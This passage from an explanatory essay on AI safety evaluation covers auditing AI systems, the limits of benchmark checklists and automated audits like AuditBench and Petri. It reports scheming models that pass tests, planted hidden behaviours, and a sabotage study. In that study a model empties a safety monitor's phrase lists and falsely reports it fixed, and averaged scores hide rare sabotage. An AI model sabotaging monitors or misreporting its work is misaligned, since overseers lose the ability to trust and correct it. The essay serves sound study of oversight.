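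Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that this theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model will get a reassuring result every time. After ten reassuring results, the chance that the model is scheming is about 9%, more than 90 times as high. Another hundred studies that rely on the same theory would hardly reduce it. Each study could be done well, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing to correct.

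Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that do research to make these problems worse. Training on human approval, like training against any imperfect checker, leaves in place the mistakes that the checker misses. AI systems may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce far more research than people have time to read carefully.

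### How strong is the argument?

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has many of the same faults. Their claim that AI research will contain more hidden errors is plausible, but nobody has measured whether it does. Their examples of current AI errors, such as false proofs and cheating on tests, are all errors that somebody caught. They propose an experiment in which one team has an AI agent hide mistakes in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them.

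Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply to part of the argument by saying that their agents are comparatively safe to use because a benchmark, not a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. This is a fair answer about the ten failures, and the unseen benchmarks and the Petri audit strengthen it. It does not answer the objection about stand-ins, since people had to choose the benchmarks and decide that they measured the right thing. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

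Carlsmith's essay suggests a different reply, which is that developers at first only have to recognise alignment research as good as that of the best people, rather than evaluate the work of a superintelligence. Experiments can improve their ability to do so. Bowkis and colleagues agree that research of this kind is worth doing, but object that success on questions with known answers may not carry over to questions without them, and that nobody can confirm that it does without some way to evaluate the harder work.

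They are also doubtful about debate, although one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent it. The parts of a safety assessment are uncertain and depend on one another in complicated ways, so a judge who assessed every part correctly could still combine them wrongly.

The argument is mainly a reason not to treat a large number of passed checks as settling the question. It does not show that open-ended judgement works better than checks. A person who reads all the evidence and forms an overall impression also has to decide which results matter and whether they are independent.

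### Questions nobody asked

A model could pass perfect tests for all ten failures in the August 2026 experiment and still have serious faults. The behaviours planted in *AuditBench* include a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and a secret wish to make users emotionally attached to the model, neither of which is among the ten. A developer could add both to the list, but it would still contain only faults that somebody had thought of.

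The choice of checks also affects where people look. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose widely studied failures that already had benchmarks, which was sensible for their purposes. They point out that a failure may lack a benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. If researchers work mostly on problems that have a score to improve, such failures could receive little attention just as they become dangerous.

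Some evidence suggests that this happens to AI auditors. In one version of the *AuditBench* experiment, the investigator could read summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the model. Petri had followed a standard set of instructions, largely about opportunities for serious sabotage. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. Half of those that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which the other investigators rarely raised.

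| | Without Petri's summaries | With Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Found that the model deferred to users who were wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Found that the model withheld information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Success across all behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

The summaries helped the investigators with one behaviour and distracted them from another. People and research organisations may respond differently, and no comparable experiment has measured how much they neglect unscored faults.

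An open-ended search can find behaviour that no list of checks includes. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before its release, the red-teaming agent built by Bricken and colleagues found that some conversations tended to drift into spiritual themes, which the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. It is unlikely that anyone would have written a test for this beforehand.

### Open-ended review misses things too

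Open-ended search for misbehaviour, the alternative to a list of checks, often fails. Without extra tools, the *AuditBench* investigator failed to name the planted behaviour in almost two thirds of its runs. It did well with behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation, such as flattery, and badly with some that appear only in special circumstances. On the hardest models to audit, none of the extra tools improved its success rate by more than about two percentage points.

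An audit can also find evidence and then lose it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions and ran the company's usual automated audit, which produced about 2,100 transcripts.

Some of the sabotage was blatant. One model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the lists of suspicious phrases the monitor searched for, then reported that the monitor was fixed. Yet the audit's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the overall report omitted these warnings.

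Rare events barely change an average. If 2,095 conversations have an average score of 2 for bad behaviour and five score 10, the overall average is 2.02. The harmless models in this experiment also behaved rather erratically, which made the difference even harder to notice.

A human auditor identified all five models correctly in under two hours. He did not have time to read every transcript, so he read some of those with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. He also knew that he was looking for saboteurs. His success depended on scores to direct his reading and a specific question about each model, and an auditor who asks only whether anything is wrong would have neither.
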